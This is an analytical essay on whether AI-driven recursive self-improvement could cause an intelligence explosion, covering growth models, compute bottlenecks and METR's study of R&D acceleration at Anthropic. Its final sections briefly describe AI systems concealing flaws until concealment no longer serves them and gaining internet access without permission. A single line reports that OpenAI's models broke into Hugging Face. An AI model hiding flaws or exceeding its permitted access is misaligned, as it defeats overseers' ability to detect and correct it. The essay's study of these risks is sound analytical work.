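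At r = 1, the larger workforce exactly makes up for the harder problems, and growth is exponential. Growth runs away only if r is above 1. The worked example, with p = 1.5, corresponds to r = 2.

This formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they duplicate one another's efforts, p is closer to 1, but the threshold stays at r = 1. The threshold rises if AI does only part of the research. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency increases total research effort by only s doublings, because the research still depends on people and experiments. Then p = 1 + s − 1/r, and growth runs away only if r × s is above 1. With r = 1.4, s would have to be above about 0.7.

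### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers need records of both how much work went into a kind of software and how much it improved. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared several ways to estimate r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes their work, explains that few fields have frequent measurements of software progress, though computer chess is an exception.

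Forethought bases much of its work on estimates like these. Its report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the hardware never changed. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* simulates this case, holding computing power fixed while AI labour grows in proportion to software quality.

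Tom Davidson of Forethought has shown how much judgement goes into estimating r. He starts at 1.4, doubles it to 2.8, and raises it to about 4 to allow for improvements made after a model's initial training. He then cuts it to about 3, because researchers in this scenario would not get more computing power for experiments every year, as they do now. He lowers it again because some past discoveries were easy to make but became available only when hardware reached a new scale. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they move the estimate by much more than the distance between 1.4 and the threshold. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even, which implies a median r of about 1.

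Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates for three areas of AI research in November 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one of the three lies entirely above the threshold. In the summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize".

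One weakness of these estimates of r is that they measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. Another is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from hardware. As Chan and colleagues note, this would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out progress made after initial training, which would make them too low.

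Chan and colleagues also calculate what the central estimates would imply if AI took over all the research and nothing else slowed progress. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, and each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If the pattern continued forever, all the remaining doublings would fit into less than two more months. The tenfold speed-up therefore occurs shortly before the model predicts infinite efficiency, where it is least reliable.

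The calculation also uses a surprising estimate, that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the rate, with r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the timing matters less than whether r is above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) puts r almost exactly at the threshold of 1. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows, and takes both to be tripling each year. But it also lists other published figures for software progress, from 1.5-fold a year in small models to 10-fold a year when every kind of improvement counts. If research effort still triples, those figures give an r from about 0.4 to 2.1.

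Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI doing only part of the research. With r = 1, they calculate that acceleration would become self-sustaining only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, raised research productivity by at least 15%. On the evidence so far, each point raises it by at most about 9%.

The estimates suggest that r is plausibly above 1, and perhaps more likely than not. This conclusion is fairly weak because the uncertainty about r is much larger than the gap between the central estimates and 1.

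### Each round takes time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model arrives all at once, after someone has designed, trained and tested it. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a training run for a frontier model can take three months or more.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time, and proves that a blow-up can happen only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If rounds can't become shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each makes a finite improvement, so capability never becomes infinite, however large the improvements are.

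In the worked example, suppose that a new system arrives every three months and that progress between releases depends on the system already in use. Capability is then about 8 after three years, instead of 16 in the continuous version. It is about 40 at year 4, when the continuous version becomes infinite, and above 1,000 a year later. A fixed generation time keeps capability from becoming infinite and delays the rise, but it doesn't make the rise manageable.

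Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Within seconds, AI can also rewrite the scaffold, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. Ord doubts that such quick changes could continue for long without a better model. He thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once they couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off.

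### A ceiling and the peak rate

Multiplying the growth rate by (1 − I/K) adds a ceiling K to the model. This factor is close to 1 while capability is low and falls to zero at the ceiling. The yearly increase becomes c × I^p × (1 − I/K), which is greatest when I = pK/(p + 1).

This gives half the ceiling when p = 1, as on the logistic curve, and 60% of it when p = 1.5. The stronger the feedback, the closer capability gets to the ceiling before the yearly increase starts to fall.

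If the ceiling in the worked example is 100, the peak rate comes after almost 3.9 years, when capability is 60. A year earlier, capability is only about 10. If the ceiling is 1,000, the peak rate comes less than six weeks later, but at a capability of 600. The ceiling therefore has very little effect on when the peak rate comes, at least when p is this large. Someone who knew p and c could predict the date fairly well without knowing how powerful the systems would become.

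People who track AI progress usually look at percentage growth or doubling times. Percentage growth starts to fall, and doubling times start to lengthen, before absolute growth peaks. With p = 1.5, percentage growth is highest when capability reaches a third of its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100, that happens about four months before absolute growth peaks. An observer could see doubling times start to lengthen and conclude that the explosion was ending, although capability still had to triple.

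Nobody knows how far self-improvement can go. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, and that the limit on efficiency is probably well beyond the brain's. The comparison is crude, but it suggests plenty of room for better algorithms. Individual parts of the process may have much lower limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so its efficiency can at most double. If AI speeds up only parts like these, growth will accelerate only briefly.

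*An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* describes a similar pattern. It estimates that, as of March 2026, AI agents could improve the best solution to an optimization problem by about as much as a month of professional work would. They then got stuck until a stronger model or better supporting software arrived. If this continues, each generation of models will bring a jump in progress, and people will have to do much of the work between jumps.

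### When computing power runs short

The derivation of p = 2 − 1/r assumed that more AI researchers would do proportionately more research. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

Economists use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how well one input can replace another. If L is labour, C is computing power, and both equal 1 today, then research output with equal shares is (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ). When ρ is 1, either input can fully replace the other. When ρ is below zero, each input becomes a bottleneck if only the other grows.

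With ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/L + 1/C), so even unlimited labour only doubles output. This is like Thorstad's example of a process with one slow part, except that the slow part is half of the work instead of a tenth. The table shows how much research output increases for other values of ρ while computing power stays fixed.

| Exponent ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
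|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 and gets a maximum speed-up of about 30 times. A small change in ρ can therefore make the difference between a modest gain and thirty years of progress in one year. The article quotes Epoch AI's argument that a bottleneck would eventually stop any acceleration if progress requires both labour and computing power. Epoch AI also says that nobody has a good estimate of how strong the bottleneck is.

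Once computing power limits research, a larger workforce no longer adds to output. The exponent p then falls from 2 − 1/r to 1 − 1/r, which is always below 1. In the worked example, with r = 2, it would drop from 1.5 to 0.5, the column with the slowest growth in the first table. A process can therefore run away for a while and then slow down while still far from the limits of intelligence.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute between researchers and computing power, using changes in their relative price. If companies use far more computing power per researcher whenever computing power becomes relatively cheap, the two are good substitutes. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to. *The Economics of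 Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls their findings inconclusive.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments of a given size, so both inputs grow together and the bottleneck disappears. But this doesn't help if the useful experiments are as large as the newest training runs. Developers would use the extra efficiency to train a more capable model, and the experiments would have to grow to match it, so the same computers would complete about as many a year as before.

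Davidson replies that software kept improving even though companies couldn't run more experiments at the size of their largest training runs. They bought more computers, but they also made those runs bigger. This is a good reason to doubt that a fixed number of large experiments would stop progress, but it doesn't show that progress could become ten times faster without more of them.

A lack of computing power could also make new algorithms less useful. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If most good ideas are like this, better algorithms will stop helping once training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they knew larger runs were coming. With fixed hardware, researchers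 might look for different algorithms.

Computing power can also grow. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their larger model, though they expect it to be slower than the software loop. Better use of existing computers could also help. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the effect of AI on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The strength of the bottlenecks is probably the least well measured of these in AI research, and it could determine whether r above 1 leads to a long or a short explosion.

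### The doomsday forecast of 1960

The failed population forecast that Thorstad cites came from an equation with p above 1. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published it in *Science* in November 1960. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could develop better technology and grow faster instead of running short of food.

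They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In the notation used here, p was about 2.01, which means that the percentage growth rate was almost proportional to the number of people. The population doubled each time the remaining time until the blow-up halved. The fit put the blow-up at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and they gave the date as Friday, November 13, 2026.

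The curve fitted very well, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. The authors calculated that Napoleon, using the data of his time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. The curve also seemed to pass later tests. Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the date.

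By then the forecast was already wrong about the growth rate. As Kendiukhov notes, hyperbolic growth had ended around 1970. The population stayed above the forecast curve for another two decades only because it was already above it when growth began to slow. Anyone who compared only the total with the forecast would have missed the change. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the population fell away from the curve in about 2000. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the real number.

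The fit was good partly because, for centuries, more people did bring more inventions, and more inventions fed more people. The equation was also flexible because it had three constants chosen to suit the data, including the date of doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a slightly different exponent with a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko uses data up to 2023 and finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, with a blow-up in 2030.

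The forecast failed because the link between technology and population growth changed. As people became richer and better educated, and gained access to contraception, they chose to have fewer children. The equation had no term for this change, and data from before 1960 could hardly have revealed it. The paper did recognize that people could change the outcome, and it called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by reducing families to just over two children. Fertility then fell in most countries, largely without such a mechanism.

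Von Foerster's equation would have failed anyway, because human generations can't shrink towards zero. By 2007 it required the population to grow by 5% a year, which is about as high as birth rates have been in the most fertile countries, before subtracting deaths. The equation therefore had to fail well before 2026, even if nobody in 1960 could have said what would replace it.

The AI equations have a similar weakness. Their estimates of r come from years when people did most of the research and computing power grew rapidly, but forecasters apply those estimates to a period when AI does the research on hardware that hardly changes.

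## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In 2026 it got an unusually close look at how the speed of progress at Anthropic changes when AI takes over part of the research, and it published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited the researchers in, according to an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it free use of their models.

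### What METR did and found

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), but they saw those models' scores and the dates when most employees gained access. Outsiders usually have only release dates, which can come months later.

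Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that can be graded. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). A model scores high by doing well on tests that other models do poorly on. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

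The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. If the gap in difficulty between the old benchmarks and the newest ones is larger than assumed, the same scores represent more progress. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

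When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 an overestimate. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are, which would leave room for a real difference between Anthropic and its rivals. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make any normal year look fast by comparison.

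Epoch AI's own index covers the whole industry. In September, Epoch reported that the best score of any public model had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was ahead of that trend and five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The index is good evidence that the frontier as a whole is still moving quickly, but it shows very little about why, and it excludes unreleased models.

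### How much of it comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the estimate that includes all developers is more accurate, the figure is about 1.3.

Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the researchers are confident the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI as an explanation. But METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

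AI was mostly helping people do research and was not yet making major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at the company described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered but could not reveal what had been removed.

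METR's reasons for the 80% figure were redacted, so readers have to take it largely on trust. The same is true of its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is unfortunate because a shortage of computing power for experiments is the most likely thing to stop a software-driven explosion early. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and said the details were commercially sensitive. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

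Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. Moving computing power from safety to capabilities could speed up capability research without any help from AI, so the check might have helped test the 80% figure as well as shown the company's priorities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

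### Code, staff polls and work led by Claude

Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but warned that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In October, Infobae reported from Anthropic's filing to sell shares that the figure had risen to over 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

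If the two figures share a baseline, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. No estimate of Anthropic's research progress rose nearly as much. Code is an input to research, and when code is easier to produce, people write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write before. An experiment that takes an afternoon to program instead of a week may still have to wait for computers, and it may still fail.

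Code volume is still some evidence of a speedup. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* calculates that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code would mean researchers were producing more than twice as much in total, even if AI helped them only with programming. This assumes the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Research as a whole could have sped up by less than a factor of two, because it also needs computing power. The weak point is the assumption about code quality, which only Anthropic has the data to check.

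In informal Slack polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already given little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because the sample was small and it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is a more relevant measure than lines of code, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. A share of the work doesn't translate directly into a speedup. If Claude had done its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work overall would have gone only about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the parts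 that people lead, or smaller, if the work it leads wasn't what limited the company's pace.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer measured all the improvement in its models. Anthropic was even less confident in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

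Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules about when models need stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The answer may depend on the baseline, since METR compared the past year with an average period that may have been slow, while the policy uses the fastest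 one.

### A different report from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its own AI progress, finding no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

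Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported this under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors. The two statements could both be true if the change was very recent, or if AI was helping with work that would otherwise have slowed down. More frequent releases also don't require faster progress, because a company can ship smaller improvements more often.

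The October report is the better evidence of the two because it compares a measured trend with an earlier one. It also provides a counterexample to arguments that infer faster progress from how much code AI writes. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the code and the capability index rose no faster than before. Anthropic may use its models more effectively, or have better models for this purpose, but Google's experience makes it harder to assume that any lab that automates its programming will soon double its pace.

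### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers often call the ability to pick promising experiments "research taste". Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the model lacked it until recently. The company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained when it had to use judgement in choosing goals.

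*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested part of this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote the code and ran it, so that coding skill couldn't decide the outcome. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, from a pool of 24 experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power it used for experiments. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model at the start of that period was only about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

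This is probably the most informative of the narrower tests, because it bears directly on the bottleneck in computing power. If a company needs half as many experiments to make each discovery, it can make twice as many discoveries on the same computers. A program that only writes code faster can't do that. But the result covers only eight tasks, and somebody else chose them, so it doesn't show whether an AI that can choose useful experiments can also choose questions that will matter in a year.

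Judging the second ability is difficult even for people. Anthropic built a separate test called TASTE, in which models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research and the right answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. It contains only 92 comparisons, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the answers 77% of the time. A model that disagrees with an answer may have poor judgement or may have seen something the experts missed, and the test can't distinguish the two.

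### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to be much more than twice as productive, as Cotra shows. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms, and AI assistance has sped up only the algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they supply two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

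Second, researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. In the simplest model, labour and computing power matter equally, and research output rises with the square root of labour. Getting two to three times the output from the same computers then takes four to nine times the labour. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months, keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour overall. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than giving each one nine assistants.

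Ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported in their polls. The agreement is not very strong confirmation, because both numbers are rough and the estimate of ten depends on treating labour and computing power as equally important. The calculation also has no solution if labour and computing power are poor substitutes. With ρ = −1 in the formula for combining them, even unlimited labour can only double research output, so AI labour could not have made algorithms improve two and a half times as fast. If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, the most severe version of the computing bottleneck argument is probably wrong.

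Cotra's last step is also a reason to doubt a runaway acceleration. If AI's contribution stayed at its current level, progress would slow again as problems got harder. The labour AI adds has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace, and has to grow even faster to increase it.

### A jump, a steeper line or a curve

A single rise in the speed of AI progress is consistent with at least three patterns. Progress may have jumped once and then returned to its old rate. It may have settled at a faster rate. Or it may still be accelerating, as it would in a runaway feedback loop.

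Data from released models alone could show a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's large model of early 2026, and no other change in the trend, as Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that the newer internal models rule this out because they continue the steeper rise. A reader of METR's report who posts as dprkay redrew its chart in several ways, and shows in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. That is still an acceleration, but part of what looks like a doubled rate would be a one-time gain from a new kind of model.

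Neither chart can establish the third story. Measuring a rate takes two points, and detecting a change in that rate takes at least three. METR's comparison has one rate before October 2025 and one after. Evidence that AI's contribution is growing has to come from other measures, such as the share of work that Claude leads or scores on TasteVal. Both rose quickly in 2026, but neither measures the speed of progress.

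### The case for a runaway in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reads METR's result as a sign that the runaway is about to begin. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group calculates that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered too fast. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

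The group reached these dates by extending several trends.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, fitted to METR's result | February 2027 |

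The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the rows depend on Anthropic's data, METR's interpretation of it, or both, so one mistake could move several dates together. The February date also becomes later if the forecasters assume that AI's speed-up was only 1.2 times in May 2026. On the other hand, they left further automation out of most of the simple projections, which would make those dates too late if a feedback loop is already working.

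Lifland and colleagues openly acknowledge that their model did badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. A miss that large gives them good reason to change their minds, but it is weaker support for the new date, which comes from the same model, particularly since they could not firmly establish what had gone wrong. Mowshowitz was less surprised, and thinks the companies had been saying all along that their internal progress was accelerating.

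### Why the effects could still be slow

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the speed of human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI transforms society. Two of them set out an earlier form of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, rather than to a separate species.

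Medicine is their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the risks to patients. People who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly tend to overlook this delay. The three authors ask whether computer simulation or different rules could make trials faster. They want institutions to change, but expect that to be slow.

They also doubt that the tests behind forecasts of self-improvement measure the right thing. Most of these tests use tasks where success is easy to verify, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. In their own project, CRUX, frontier agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is the best available reason not to extend METR's figure beyond well-specified tasks. The evidence will date quickly,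 though, because the models have changed since, and the researchers plan to repeat the test.

The argument about institutions is persuasive for hospitals, courts and schools, but much less so inside an AI company, where staff can use a new training algorithm without anyone's approval. Kapoor and his co-authors could therefore be right about how quickly AI affects society even if Lifland and colleagues are right about how quickly research advances. Some harmful effects also don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though that company hadn't decided to use them.

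### Measurements that would tell these views apart

The simplest test is to keep measuring Anthropic's index, with internal models included. Scores now rise by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's chart. After six months, they will be about 14 or 15 points higher if that rate stays constant, and about 17 points higher if the rate grows 1.9-fold over the coming year. Errors in a few scores could easily hide that difference of two or three points. After a full year, the gains would be about 29 and 41 points, which would be hard to confuse. People who expect a runaway in 2027 may therefore not get clear confirmation from the index until much of it has happened.

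The index also has to stay accurate over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores level off even if their abilities are still improving.

Comparable figures from Google DeepMind and OpenAI would help identify the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI assistance caused it, labs with equally good models should speed up too, perhaps a few months later. If Google's index continues its old trend through 2027 while AI does more and more of Google's work, something particular to Anthropic becomes a better explanation.

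Better surveys could show whether researchers are about ten times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes surveying employees who understand exactly what each kind of speed-up means, then collecting data on whether they use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Its author would substantially shorten his forecasts if the measured speed-up were much higher than he expects.

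A more direct test of the feedback loop is to measure how much each additional point on the index raises research productivity. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, this gain is still too small for the acceleration to sustain itself. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's result that the gain per point must have been rising lately. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed from METR's report may include the data needed to check this.

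New rounds of CRUX would be the most useful evidence on the gap between well-specified and open-ended work. If reviewers begin to accept papers that agents wrote from start to finish, one of the main reasons for doubting a runaway will be gone. If reviewers keep rejecting such papers while benchmark scores climb another 29 points, the benchmarks probably measure something narrower than research.

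The claim about institutions needs evidence from outside the labs, such as how long new drugs take to reach patients. Kapoor and colleagues plan to track specific benefits and harms, and disruption in the labour market. If AI research became several times faster and those measures barely changed, their view of the effects would look right.

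## The claim that hidden weaknesses appear near peak capability

If AI research keeps accelerating, inspectors will have less time with each model, so the point at which its flaws become visible will matter a great deal. The hidden-weakness claim is that a powerful system's flaws exist while it is still weak, go unnoticed at that stage, and become visible only near its peak capability, the highest level it ever reaches.

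A model's weights stay fixed after training. Better tools can still make the model more capable, but most of the rise in capability happens from one model to the next. A flaw can therefore be present "all along" only if each new model inherits it, for instance from a training method that its developers keep using.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) probably contains the closest published statement of the claim. Yudkowsky writes that many problems of aligning a superintelligence "will not naturally appear at pre-dangerous, passively-safe levels of capability". He means a dangerous level, though, not a peak, and capability could keep rising long after a system reaches it. One of his examples is a system that can get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble nanotechnology it has designed.

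In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) make a similar-sounding claim about the weaknesses of society. They argue that conflicts over issues like inequality and shared resources have stayed manageable partly because people and institutions act slowly, and that advanced AI would remove this delay. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another within milliseconds threw financial markets into turmoil. An AI with no flaws could have this effect, so their argument doesn't help predict when an AI's flaws will appear.

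There are at least four reasons why a flaw might become apparent late, and each gives a different version of the claim:

1. Greater reach: the flaw stays the same, but it costs more as the system does more.
2. A trigger: the flaw has no effect until the system passes some level of performance.
3. Concealment: a capable system hides the flaw until hiding it no longer serves the system's aims.
4. Heavier use: the more people use a system, the more of its flaws they find.

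### Greater reach

Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and fails once in every 1,000, or 1,000 times a day. Its successor fails only once in every 10,000 tasks, but people trust it more and give it 100 million tasks a day, so it fails 10,000 times a day. If each failure also does ten times as much damage, perhaps because the new model can move money instead of only answering questions, the daily damage is a hundred times as great.

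The total number of failures may start falling before capability peaks. If the next model again fails a tenth as often but the number of tasks only doubles, failures drop to 2,000 a day, which means they would have peaked one generation before the most capable model.

A flaw that causes one failure in 1,000 tasks is easy to measure, so it isn't really hidden. People are more likely to misjudge how much harm it will do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warns that a small flaw in how a highly capable system understands its objective could cause a catastrophe, even if the objective its developers intended was safe.

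Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability and access for people to lose control of them once misalignment or an ordinary malfunction occurs. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state, because more capable systems will be useful in higher-stakes work such as defence. They also think malfunctions might still happen even if researchers solve alignment. Their argument is theoretical and they give no probabilities, but they explain how a fault that is tolerable in a weaker system could become intolerable in one with more ability and access.

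On this version of the claim, total damage should rise as a system is used more widely and given more access, even while its failure rate falls. Safety work can prevent that if it improves reliability fast enough. Airlines carry many times as many passengers as they did in the early 1970s, yet fewer people die in airliner crashes each year. Wider use and access therefore don't always increase total damage, but they are a good reason to expect an increase where safety work falls behind.

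### A trigger beyond the tested range

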